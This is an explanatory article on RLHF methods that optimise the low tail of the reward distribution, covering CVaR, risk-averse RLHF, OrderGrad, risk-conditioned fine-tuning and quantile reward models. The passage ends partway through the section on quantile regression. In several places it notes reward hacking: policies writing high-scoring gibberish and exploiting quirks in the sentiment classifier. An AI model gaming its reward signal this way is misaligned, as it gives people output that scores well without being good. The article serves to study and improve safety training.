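# Reducing very bad language model outputs by optimising the tail of the reward distribution

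## Average reward, the left tail, and what a tail objective changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers people usefully. A reward model trained on human preferences scores each answer, and the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. Training raises the average score, but the average can rise while a few answers stay very bad, and in a chat model those few can matter more than all the others. In *Beyond Expectations*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2025) argue that maximising average reward does not sufficiently control rare events such as harmful conversations and insecure code.

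Since about 2023, researchers have proposed several objectives that optimise the low end of the scores, either instead of the average or alongside it. Most of the mathematics comes from finance. Judging the results requires checking how each author defines "tail", because the term is used for at least three different things, and improving one can leave the others unchanged.

### How a preference becomes a score

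The raw material is a set of comparisons. A person sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. To turn these choices into scores, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The model assumes that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}.$$

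Equal scores give an even chance. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of four points 98%. Training adjusts the reward model until the choices that people actually made are as probable as possible. In symbols, it minimises

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\left[\log P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\right],$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected.

This formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 3 to every score for one prompt does not change the loss. A score of -4 therefore does not in itself mean that an answer is harmful, and any threshold between acceptable and unacceptable answers has to be set some other way. Because scores can shift like this, problems also arise later, when scores from different prompts are ranked together.

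With the reward model fixed, RLHF proper begins. The policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, written $\pi$. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before RLHF. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average score when the prompts $x$ come from a dataset $D$ and the policy writes the answers $y$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ sets how much straying costs. The penalty exists because the reward model is only an approximation of human judgement. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) gives the plain reason: without the penalty the policy finds text that scores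 well and is gibberish.

The penalty can also be applied to each answer separately, giving $G(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\left(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right)$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as it was before RLHF, that answer loses about 0.23 points. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tail on $G$, so an answer can count among the worst partly because the policy has made it much more likely than it was under the reference policy, even if the reward model scores it reasonably well.

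### What an average hides

Suppose model A scores 5 on each of ten answers, while model B scores 6 on nine answers and -4 on one. Both average 5, so average reward cannot distinguish them. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) make this criticism even of Safe RLHF, an earlier method that scores harm separately and limits its average, because good answers can still offset bad ones in that average.

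Ordinary RLHF also discourages B's bad answer, since turning the -4 into a 6 would raise B's average by a whole point. The policy that exactly maximises the RLHF formula multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales. With $\beta = 1$, if one answer scores 10 points below another, its odds relative to that answer fall by a factor of about 22,000. Real training stops well short of this optimum, because its updates come from answers sampled from the current model and one set of weights has to serve every prompt. A failure in one answer out of ten appears in the samples constantly, but a failure of the same size in one answer out of 10,000 lowers the average by only a thousandth of a point and is absent from most batches. The case for tail objectives therefore rests partly on how training behaves in practice, and only partly on the average being the wrong thing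 to optimise.

### Quantile, CVaR and failure frequency

The reward distribution shows how often each score occurs when we draw prompts, sample the model's answers, and score them. Its lowest-scoring part is the left tail. Three numbers describe that tail in different ways.

A quantile is the score below which a stated fraction of answers falls. The finance name is value at risk, or VaR. For a risk level $\alpha$ and a random score $Z$,

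$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}.$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of answers. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it averages the worst tenth, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the mean of all answers. Failure frequency is the probability that an answer falls below a fixed standard of acceptability, which someone has to choose.

Here are models A and B again, with a third model C that scores 6.5 on eight answers and -1 on two. The threshold for an acceptable answer is a score of 0.

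| Model | Average | 20% quantile | CVaR at 0.1 | CVaR at 0.2 | Failure frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ten 5s) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| B (nine 6s, one -4) | 5 | 6 | -4 | 1 | 10% |
| C (eight 6.5s, two -1s) | 5 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 20% |

CVaR ranks A above B, with 5 against -4 for the worst tenth of answers and 5 against 1 for the worst fifth. The 20% quantile ranks B above A, because B's one disastrous answer falls below the quantile and its severity has no effect. The order of B and C depends on the CVaR level. C fails twice as often as B, but its failures are milder, so it scores higher than B at 0.1. It scores lower at 0.2, where B's average includes its second-worst answer, a 6.

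A method can make failures less frequent but more severe, or the reverse. If B's bad answer dropped from -4 to -40, its failure frequency and 20% quantile would not change, but its CVaR at 0.1 would fall to -40. Someone who must report every breach of a rule will care mostly about frequency. When harms range from a rude remark to a fatal instruction, severity matters most, and a count of failures doesn't measure it. CVaR helps there only if the reward model's scores track how bad the harm is.

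There is a small trap in the definition. Chaudhary and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, write CVaR as the mean of all outcomes at or below the quantile. For B at $\alpha = 0.2$ the quantile is 6, every answer lies at or below 6, and the formula returns 5 where the right answer is 1. The trouble comes from ties, and it mostly disappears when scores vary continuously. A formula due to the mathematicians R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev avoids it:

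$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\eta - Z,\, 0)\right]\right\}.$$

The number $\eta$ is a trial threshold. Each answer below it incurs a penalty equal to its shortfall, and dividing by $\alpha$ scales the penalties up. For B at $\alpha = 0.2$, the best threshold is 6. One answer in ten falls 10 points below it, so the expected shortfall is 1 and the formula gives $6 - 1/0.2 = 1$. The formula is also convenient for training because we can learn $\eta$ by gradient ascent along with the model's parameters, as Liu and colleagues do.

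Some papers score harm as a cost, which puts bad answers in the upper tail. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025), for example, defines CVaR at level $q$ as the average of the quantiles from $q$ up to 1, so a level of 0.9 means the worst tenth. In a reward-based paper, the same slice has level 0.1.

In finance, CVaR is also called expected shortfall, and it measures the average loss on bad days. Rockafellar and Uryasev published their method for optimising it in 2000. Reinforcement learning researchers later used it for agents that must avoid rare disasters, and Chaudhary and colleagues cite work from 2015 that adapted both of the field's main families of algorithms to CVaR. Chaudhary and colleagues then applied it to language models, with an algorithm that trains on the worst answers in each batch. CVaR is one of the spectral risk measures, which average the quantiles with more weight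 on the bad ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) builds on these measures.

### Three things that go by the name of "the tail"

All the definitions above apply to any random score $Z$, whatever makes it random. Papers differ on the source of that randomness.

Scores vary between prompts and, because the model's output is random, between answers to the same prompt. The pooled tail is the lowest-scoring part of the answers to many different prompts, taken together. Chittepu and colleagues work with a distribution of this sort, drawing a prompt and then an answer and recording the harm score of each pair. The per-prompt tail is the worst of the answers to a single prompt, such as the worst few when a chat model is asked one question a hundred times. Liu and colleagues compute the CVaR of each prompt's answers separately, then average over prompts.

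The worst half of a set of answers can differ depending on whether we pool answers across prompts or take each prompt separately. Suppose an easy prompt yields two answers that score 6 and 2, and a hard prompt yields two that score 1 and -1. If we pool all four, the worst half is both answers to the hard prompt, which average 0. If we take the worst half for each prompt, we get the 2 and the -1, which average 0.5.

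Raising the easy prompt's poor answer from 2 to 5 increases the per-prompt figure from 0.5 to 2 but leaves the pooled figure unchanged. Raising the hard prompt's better answer from 1 to 1.8 instead increases the pooled figure from 0 to 0.4 but leaves the per-prompt figure unchanged. Each improvement therefore contributes nothing to the objective of a training method that optimises the other figure. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, which maximises over a threshold $\eta$, a pooled objective uses one threshold for all prompts, while a per-prompt objective allows each prompt its own. Since the per-prompt maximisation could still choose the same threshold for every prompt, its result is never below the pooled one for the same model at the same risk level. A model can therefore look better in a paper that reports the per-prompt figure than in one that reports the pooled figure.

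The pooled tail fills up with answers to hard prompts, including some prompts that no answer could score well on. A dangerous request may be one of these if the reward model mainly rewards helpfulness, because even a perfect refusal then scores poorly and training keeps returning to an answer it cannot improve. Pooling also depends on how scores compare between prompts, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not determine. Adding 3 to both of the hard prompt's scores makes them 4 and 2 and fits the preference data equally well, but the pooled worst half then contains one answer from each prompt. The per-prompt worst half does not change. A real reward model does have some offset for each prompt, since one network scores them all, but the training comparisons do not constrain that offset directly.

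The per-prompt tail has the opposite defect. It gives the worst half of the answers to an easy, harmless prompt the same weight as the worst half of the answers to a dangerous one, even if the easy prompt's worst answer is fine. It also takes more computation to estimate, because a meaningful estimate of the worst tenth requires many answers to each prompt.

Even specialists switch between the per-prompt and pooled definitions of the tail. Liu and colleagues write the objective of Chaudhary's method in the per-prompt form, but the algorithm that Chaudhary and colleagues describe pools answers across prompts. It samples one answer for each prompt in a batch, ranks the whole batch by score and keeps the lowest. Chaudhary and colleagues use a third definition in their headline results. In the film-review task, they trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue a review in a positive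 tone, with an automatic sentiment classifier as the scorer. The tail in these results is the set of prompts that themselves score -2.5 or lower, before the trained model adds anything. Good performance on this set means that the model can continue negative openings in a positive tone. It does not directly measure the model's worst continuations, because the set excludes bad continuations of positive openings and the reported figure is an average over the set.

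The remaining source of variation is the people who judge. If many people rate the same answer to the same prompt, their ratings will differ. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, illustrate this with a chatbot that advises American school students on college admissions. In their example, 80% of users come from high-income families, and the company asks users whether they want to hear about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Most would rather see something else, but for the minority, hearing about the grant may determine whether they can afford college.

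Suppose that low-income users are a fifth of all users and would rate an answer with the grant information at 5 and an answer without it at -5, while everyone else would give 4 and 5. The average rating is higher with the information, 4.2 against 3, and the gap is much wider in the worst fifth of ratings, 4 against -5. But the answer without the information wins 80% of comparisons, and an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to those comparisons scores it higher by about 1.4 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove the general result: with mixed raters, this kind of training ranks answers by how often they win comparisons, much like an election by Borda count, and the strength of a minority's feelings can be lost. Neither a pooled nor a per-prompt tail objective can repair this, because both start from the single score, which no longer reflects the disagreement. Siththaranjan and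 colleagues propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that one can act on the low end of the range.

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent example of the same idea. It treats satisfaction with a fixed answer as a random quantity that varies over users and raters, and it takes disagreement into account when choosing among a model's candidate answers, without retraining. The paper notes that penalising the spread of ratings is not equivalent to CVaR. For example, ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 9 have more spread than four 5s, but their lower tail is no worse.

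### A failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers

Risk levels of 0.05 or 0.1 can be very coarse for a chat product. Suppose that one of 10,000 answers is a catastrophe that scores -50, 499 are poor and score -1, and the remaining 9,500 score 5. The 5% quantile is -1, and CVaR at 0.05 is about -1.1. Training then lifts 498 of the poor answers to 2 but turns the other into a second catastrophe. The 5% quantile rises to 2 and CVaR at 0.05 rises to about 1.8, even though catastrophes have become twice as frequent.

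The quantile misses this because it does not depend on how bad the answers below it are. CVaR does include the catastrophes, but at this risk level each has a weight of one in 500. In the original model, raising the single catastrophe to the level of the poor answers would improve CVaR at 0.05 by a tenth of a point. Raising each of the 499 poor answers by a tenth of a point would improve it by about the same amount, and is probably much easier to achieve through training. A model that gives fewer poor answers may also give fewer catastrophic ones, since the two may well share causes. But this has to be measured for each model, and a shift in the 5% quantile does not establish it.

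Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.0001 would focus the objective on the worst one in 10,000 answers, but a batch of 512 sampled answers contains a failure that rare only about one time in twenty. The published experiments use much larger values. Chaudhary and colleagues compare settings from 0.2 to 0.4 for GPT-2 on film reviews. Liu and colleagues train at levels from 0.1 to 0.9, and their main results come from a model of only 70 million parameters, with automatic classifiers and a learned cost model as scorers. Their smallest setting covers a share of answers a thousand times as large as one in 10,000. They also found no accepted procedure for choosing the level in any field that uses CVaR. Practitioners follow a regulation or try several values, which in energy applications usually lie between 0.01 and 0.1.

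The obvious alternative is to penalise low scores more heavily, but *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that this usually lowers average performance. Heavier penalties also have no effect on a failure that never appears among the samples. The paper's method therefore changes the sampling to search for low-scoring answers throughout training.

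## Training on the worst answers in each batch: risk-averse RLHF and its successors

The simplest way to train on the left tail is to sample a batch of answers, discard the good ones and update the model on the rest. Chaudhary and colleagues presented this method, which they call risk-averse RLHF, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. It changes little in ordinary RLHF. Each training iteration goes as follows:

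1. Draw a batch of $B$ prompts and let the current model write one answer to each.
2. Score every answer with a fixed reward model.
3. Rank the answers by score and keep the $B_0$ lowest.
4. Update the model on those $B_0$ answers only, with the usual KL penalty for straying from the reference policy.

The update uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. PPO trains a second output of the network, called the critic, to predict how well the model will score. It then makes answers more likely if they score above the prediction and less likely if they score below it. In risk-averse RLHF, the critic also learns only from the kept answers.

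Ranking adds almost no computation. The waste lies in generation, since the model still has to write all the answers that training then ignores.

In the film-review experiment, a run has 194 iterations with batches of 128, or about 24,800 answers for a training set of 25,000 reviews, so the model answers each prompt about once. If that answer happens to score well, the prompt may drop out of training, even if the model would have answered it badly on most other attempts. The method can find prompts that the model tends to answer badly, but it has little chance of finding a rare bad answer to an easy prompt.

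### Why training begins with whole batches

Training on the worst answers from the start can prevent a policy from ever training on good ones. Suppose that a good answer scores 1, a bad one scores 0, and the model gives good answers 30% of the time. At a risk level of 0.4, the method trains on the lowest-scoring 40 answers in a batch of 100, which are all bad and all score 0. Because their scores are identical, they provide no signal for the update. The method discards the 30 good answers, which show what the model should do more often.

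With pass/fail scores, CVaR at 0.4 is 0 for every success rate up to 60%, so improving from 30% to 50% does not raise it. Graded scores would provide some signal, but the model would mostly learn to produce mild failures instead of severe ones.

The remedy comes from CeSoR, an algorithm that Greenberg and colleagues published in 2022 for reinforcement learning in general. As Chaudhary and colleagues describe it, CeSoR combines a gradual "soft-risk" schedule with a sampler that seeks out difficult conditions. They adapted the schedule. For the first $i_0$ iterations the model trains on the whole batch. The number of kept answers then falls at a constant rate until iteration $i_1$, when it reaches the fraction $\alpha$ of the batch, and it stays there. Between those two points, iteration $i$ keeps

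$$B_0 = \left\lceil B \left(1 - (1-\alpha)\,\frac{i - i_0}{i_1 - i_0}\right)\right\rceil$$

answers, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose a run has 100 iterations, batches of 100 answers and a risk level of 0.4. The model trains on whole batches up to iteration 30, after which the share of answers kept falls linearly to 40% at iteration 95 and stays there. At iteration 60, 30 of the 65 iterations in the decline have passed, so the share is $1 - 0.6 \times 30/65$, or 72.3%, and the model trains on the 73 answers with the lowest rewards, rounding up. At iteration 80 it trains on the lowest 54.

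The real runs followed nearly the same pattern, so they focused less narrowly on the worst answers than the stated risk level suggests. In the film-review run, which had a risk level of 0.4, the model trained on the worst 40% of the batch only in the last ten of 194 iterations. Over the whole run, it trained on almost three-quarters of the answers it wrote. For Jigsaw, one of the two toxicity tasks, the risk level was 0.2, and the batch reached its final size of 26 answers only for the last 15 of 288 iterations.

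It is hard to tell how much the schedule contributes. Chaudhary and colleagues compared four settings on film reviews. Cutting the whole-batch phase from 30 iterations to one changed the average reward only from 1.57 to 1.62. But all four settings shrank the batch gradually over most of training, so none started with just the worst 40%. The models also began from supervised fine-tuning on positive or non-toxic text, which gave them some successes to build on.

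### What the experiments found

In all three tasks, the model continues a text. In the film-review task, it reads up to 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of an IMDB review and writes up to 48 more. The aim is positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier supplies the reward. Jigsaw consists of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters have labelled for toxicity. The model reads up to eight tokens and writes up to 32. RealToxicityPrompts uses sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the model reads 32 tokens and writes 32. In both of these tasks, the aim is non-toxic text, and an automatic toxicity classifier supplies the reward.

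The main results, from GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, are average scores for continuations of the worst prompts in a random sample of 5,000 test prompts. Higher scores are better in every row, and the numbers in brackets are standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Task | GPT-2 before training | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
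| Film reviews | -2.61 | -2.47 | -1.16 (0.37) | -0.44 (0.51) |
| Jigsaw | 0.35 | 0.53 | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 1.15 | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

Risk-averse RLHF does better on all three tasks. The film-review gap is the largest but also the least certain. It is about twice its standard error, which is only suggestive with three runs per method. The two toxicity gaps are smaller but much more consistent across runs, at roughly ten and five standard errors.

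Chaudhary and colleagues also compared their method with Quark, an earlier fine-tuning method for unlearning undesirable behaviour. Quark scored -2.01 on film reviews, 1.52 on Jigsaw and 2.59 on RealToxicityPrompts. These scores come from published Quark models with 762 million parameters, so the networks differ as well as the training methods. The RLHF column is the fairer comparison because their method and standard RLHF start from the same fine-tuned GPT-2.

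The improvement came with a modest rise in perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. On a fixed set of positive film reviews written by people, perplexity was 44.3 with RLHF and 47.4 with risk-averse RLHF, about 7% higher. This is only indirect evidence about the quality of the model's own writing. Measures of word variety barely changed, and the model did not keep repeating a word like "great", which would be an easy way to get a high score from a sentiment classifier.

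The larger test used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on film reviews. The average on the worst prompts rose from -1.51 with RLHF to -1.11 with the risk-averse version, while perplexity rose from 22.1 to 23.0. Each method was run only once, and a 24-hour limit on computing time stopped training after 70% of the data. Memory limits restricted the batch size to eight, so the risk level of 0.4 used for GPT-2 would leave four answers to train on. They also forced the researchers to use the small fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference policy, so the KL penalty pulled GPT-J towards a model about a fiftieth of its size. The result is consistent with the GPT-2 results, but provides little evidence about how the method scales.

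### Hard prompts, average scores and a shared judge

The claim that Chaudhary and colleagues make is that their method reduces rare but significant harmful outputs. Their experiments support something narrower.

The "tail" in the table is again a set of hard prompts, with a cut-off of -2.5 for film reviews. These prompts are not especially rare. At least 1,822 of the 25,000 test reviews, or about 7%, are in the tail, because that many score below -2.8. For the two toxicity tasks, the cut-off is +5. Half of the test prompts are toxic by construction, so this tail probably includes a large share of the test set. A model that turned one harmless comment in a thousand into abuse could still do very well in the table.

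Each figure is also an average over those prompts, so it does not show how often the model fails. Risk-averse RLHF's film-review average of -0.44 could come from continuations that all score close to -0.44, or from continuations that score 2 half the time and -2.9 the other half. In the second case, if the RLHF model's continuations also scored either 2 or -2.9, its average of -1.16 would mean that it failed about 64% of the time. Risk-averse RLHF would then have cut the failure rate on these hard prompts to 50%, which would be a real improvement but still far from rare failure. Measuring the failure rate would require setting a threshold for an unacceptable continuation and counting the continuations that score below it.

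The evaluation used the same classifiers that supplied the reward in training. The test prompts were new to the model, but if it had learned to exploit a quirk in a classifier, the evaluation counted that as success. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off at "The acting". Ordinary RLHF continues with a muddled passage that scores -1.50. Risk-averse RLHF continues that the acting was fantastic and that the writer would watch the film over and over again. This scores 0.69, although a human reader might think the review contradicts itself in mid-sentence.

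Risk-averse RLHF also achieved a higher average reward than RLHF, even though RLHF is designed to maximise that average. With GPT-J, it averaged 1.24 over all test reviews, compared with 1.01 for RLHF. In a single GPT-2 run on RealToxicityPrompts, it averaged 4.58, compared with 4.29. Lowering the risk level from 0.4 to 0.2 raised GPT-2's average reward on film reviews from 1.57 to 1.76 and its perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

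If ordinary RLHF had already found the best policy for its objective, a method with a different objective could beat its raw average reward only by moving further from the reference policy. So either the RLHF runs stopped before reaching that best policy, or the risk-averse runs gained extra reward by moving further from the reference policy, or both. Concentrating on hard prompts may be a faster way to learn, because prompts that already score well provide little training signal. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the higher perplexity to more aggressive adjustments.

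Ordinary RLHF with more iterations or a weaker penalty might therefore achieve part of the gain on hard prompts. A better test would train both methods until they reached the same average reward, or the same distance from the reference policy, and then compare their tails.

None of the tasks involves answering questions either. The researchers list this as a limitation and describe text continuation as a foundation for later work on conversational AI.

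### The update is not quite the gradient of CVaR

Keeping the lowest answers and running PPO on them looks like maximising CVaR, but the two differ. Earlier work on risk-averse reinforcement learning gives an estimate of the true gradient, the direction in which small changes to the model raise CVaR fastest. For a batch with scores $R_i$ and an estimated quantile $\hat q$, and with correction factors for unusual sampling left out, it is

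$$\frac{1}{\alpha B}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The weight $R_i - \hat q$ is never positive. The formula lowers the probability of each bad answer in proportion to how far its reward falls below the quantile, and an answer at the quantile gets a weight of zero.

Suppose four answers score -4, 1, 5 and 6, and the risk level is 0.5. The quantile is 1, so the formula gives the answer scoring -4 a weight of -5 and every other answer a weight of 0. Risk-averse RLHF keeps the answers scoring -4 and 1. Its implementation compares their scores with the critic's predictions, then rescales the results so they average zero over the kept text. If the critic predicted the same value for both answers, the update would make the one scoring -4 less likely and the one scoring 1 more likely.

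Reinforcing an answer with a reward of 1 helps if the prompt is so hard that 1 is a good score, but if the prompt is easy, it makes a poor answer more likely. With one answer per prompt, the algorithm can distinguish these cases only by the critic's prediction. In practice, risk-averse RLHF is a mixture of CVaR optimisation and ordinary RLHF on hard prompts.

OrderGrad, from June 2026, offers a more exact way to do it. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Grad*, start from order statistics, the values one gets by sorting a sample. Draw $k$ answers, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and give each rank a weight. The objective is the expected weighted sum

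$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j R_{(j)}\right],$$

where $R_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest score. Equal weights give the mean. Weight on the top rank alone gives the expected best of $k$ attempts, and weight on the lowest ranks gives an approximation to CVaR. Parmas and colleagues derive a gradient estimate that is correct on average for any choice of weights.

The estimate weights each answer by the average objective over the pairs that contain it, minus the average over the pairs that don't. Suppose the objective is the lower score of two answers drawn at random from the same four. Pairs that contain the 5 have lower scores of -4, 1 and 5, an average of 0.67. Pairs formed from the other three answers have lower scores of -4, -4 and 1, an average of -2.33. The difference gives the 5 a weight of 3. The same calculation gives the 6 a weight of 3, the 1 a weight of 0.33, and the -4 a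 weight of -6.33.

The good answers now contribute to the update. The answers scoring 5 and 6 receive equal credit, because making a good answer even better doesn't improve the lower tail. The rest of the calculation is a sort and a weighted sum, which takes about a millisecond even for a batch of around 10,000.

The estimate is exact for the finite-sample objective, which only approximates CVaR. For instance, the expected lowest score of five answers puts only about 67% of its weight on the worst fifth of the distribution. A larger $k$ concentrates more weight on the worst answers but makes the estimate noisier.

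Parmas and colleagues confirm this trade-off in a mathematical test of a lower-tail objective, without a language model. They draw a number from a normal distribution, score it by minus its square, and compare their estimates with the exact gradient of CVaR at 0.2. Their language-model experiments train on mathematics problems and reward the best few answers in each group, the opposite tail. One experiment also applies weights to the lowest length costs to encourage shorter solutions. OrderGrad therefore supplies a sounder estimator for tail training, but these mathematics experiments provide no evidence that it makes harmful answers rarer.

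### A risk measure inside preference training

The methods so far need newly sampled answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains a language model on stored pairs of preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. It therefore has no batch of new answers from which to keep the worst. Ra-DPO, a risk-aware version presented at NeurIPS in 2025, adds risk aversion through a nested risk measure, which assesses risk at each step of a sequence, working backwards from the end, instead of once for the complete answer.

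A two-step example shows how much nesting CVaR changes the meaning of a risk level. Suppose the first word of an answer leads to one of two equally likely branches. One branch ends with a score of 6 or 2 and the other with 4 or -4, each equally likely. Ordinary CVaR at 0.5 averages the worst two of the four outcomes, -4 and 2, and gives -1. Nested CVaR at 0.5 first takes the worse outcome within each branch, 2 and -4, and then the worse of those two, which is -4.

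Two nested steps at a risk level of 0.5 single out the worst quarter of outcomes, and ten would single out the worst one in 1,024. A chat model's answers run to hundreds of tokens, so a nested risk level of 0.5 can be far more cautious than the same level in risk-averse RLHF. Matching the two levels therefore doesn't make the results comparable.

### One model for many risk levels

Risk-averse RLHF fixes the risk level before training, so a company that wanted a cautious model for medical questions and a freer one for fiction would have to train two models. Liu and colleagues (September 2026) train a single model that takes the risk level as an input alongside the prompt, so whoever runs the model can choose the level for each question. During training, the algorithm draws the level at random from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

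Their objective is the per-prompt CVaR, which requires several answers to each prompt. For every combination of prompt and risk level, the model writes 32 answers, and a small extra network predicts the threshold $\eta$ below which the tail begins. The network adjusts its threshold by the quantity

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of answers below } \eta}{\alpha}.$$

If the risk level is 0.5 and 20 of the 32 answers lie below the threshold, this equals -0.25, and the threshold moves down. It stops moving when half of the answers lie below it. Apart from a term for the KL penalty, the update to the language model has the same form as the CVaR gradient above, with the learned threshold in place of the batch quantile. Because each prompt has its own threshold, the bad answers to an easy prompt contribute to the update even when they would score above the threshold for a pooled batch.

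This takes far more sampling. The published settings of eight prompts per iteration, 32 answers per prompt and 10,000 iterations require 2.56 million answers, about a hundred times as many as the GPT-2 film-review run. Low risk levels make the problem worse, because the bound Liu and colleagues prove on the error of the threshold's gradient grows with $1/\alpha^2$, so lowering $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the bound by 100.

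The researchers tried giving the model the risk level as an instruction in the prompt and using it to adjust the network's parameters. The second method worked better. Their preferred version adds five sets of small adjustments to the attention layers, and a tiny network sets how much of each to use at each risk level. This adds about 1% to the parameter count of Pythia-70M, an open model with 70 million parameters.

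They tested the model at four levels it had not seen in training. The model wrote 64 answers to each test prompt, and the level sets what share of the lowest-scoring answers is averaged to give the result. At a level of 0.2, for example, the result is the average score of the lowest 13. The table shows results for the safety task, which covers 19 categories of harm. A separate 7-billion-parameter cost model scores harmfulness, with the sign reversed so that higher means safer.

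| Pythia-70M on the safety task | CVaR at 0.2 | CVaR at 0.4 | CVaR at 0.6 | CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | -2.83 | -2.66 | -2.60 | -2.38 |
| Risk-averse RLHF trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
| Risk-averse RLHF trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Risk-averse RLHF, a separate model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned RLHF, one model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

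The single risk-conditioned model comes within 0.04 points of the separately trained risk-averse models, with standard deviations of around 0.2 over five seeds. Its claimed advantage is convenience, since one model replaces four. Liu and colleagues also used their own algorithm to train a separate model for each risk level, and these models beat risk-averse RLHF in most cases. They suggest that training on only the lowest-scoring answers is less effective than using their gradient.

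Comparing training at 0.1 with training at 0.9 tests more directly whether tail objectives matter. The paper has no ordinary RLHF baseline, and training at 0.9 is the closest substitute in the comparison because it uses nearly all the answers. In these figures, moving from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the score of the worst fifth of answers by almost three points without hurting the broader average.

Liu and colleagues also had a different language model, Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, rate the answers for safety from 0 to 10. This addresses the problem of a shared judge in the earlier experiments. Gemma's ratings slightly favoured the separately trained risk-averse models over the single risk-conditioned one in 11 of 12 comparisons, with win rates of up to 56%. The risk-conditioned model beat the untrained one in almost every comparison on the safety task. Win rates compare answers in general,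 though, and do not isolate the worst ones. The researchers list the lack of human raters as a limitation.

The reported scores need checking before anyone relies on them. Liu and colleagues repeated the safety task with Pythia-2.8B, which is 40 times larger than Pythia-70M, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. These results ought to be independent confirmation, but for risk-averse RLHF trained at the five fixed levels, all 20 Pythia-2.8B scores are exactly 0.05 higher than the corresponding Pythia-70M scores. The Llama scores are 0.11 higher in 18 cases and 0.12 higher in the other two. On film reviews and RealToxicityPrompts, the two Pythia models' scores differ throughout by exactly 0.01 and exactly 0.005, respectively. Differences between separate training runs should vary much more than this, given standard deviations of about 0.2 on the safety task.

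The film-review results for Pythia-70M also include two figures that cannot both be correct. The risk-averse RLHF model trained at 0.9 averages 0.29 over the worst fifth of its answers and 0.89 over the worst four-fifths. The answers in between would then have to average 1.09, but the score is the probability that a continuation is positive, so it cannot exceed 1.

A reporting error or a difference in how the researchers calculated the figures may explain both anomalies. Until they are explained, the three-point gain in the worst fifth and the near-tie with risk-averse RLHF are weak evidence. The code is public, so other researchers can repeat the runs, ideally with ordinary RLHF as a baseline.

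## Scoring each answer with a range instead of a number: quantile reward models

The methods so far give each answer a single score, so an answer that most people like and a few find appalling can still score well. In *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, published in September 2024, Nicolai Dorka of the University of Freiburg trains a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. Dorka then trains the policy on a reward that gives extra weight to the low end of that range.

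### Quantile regression

Suppose ten people rate the same answer. Nine give it a 6 and one gives it a -4, so the mean is 5 and the 5% quantile is -4. Ordinary regression minimises squared error and would predict the mean. Quantile regression, a long-established statistical method, uses an asymmetric loss instead. For a quantile level $\tau$ and a prediction $q$, each rating $z$ costs

$$\ell_\tau(z, q) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(z - q) & \text{if } z \ge q, \\ (1-\tau)\,(q - z) & \text{if } z < q. \end{cases}$$

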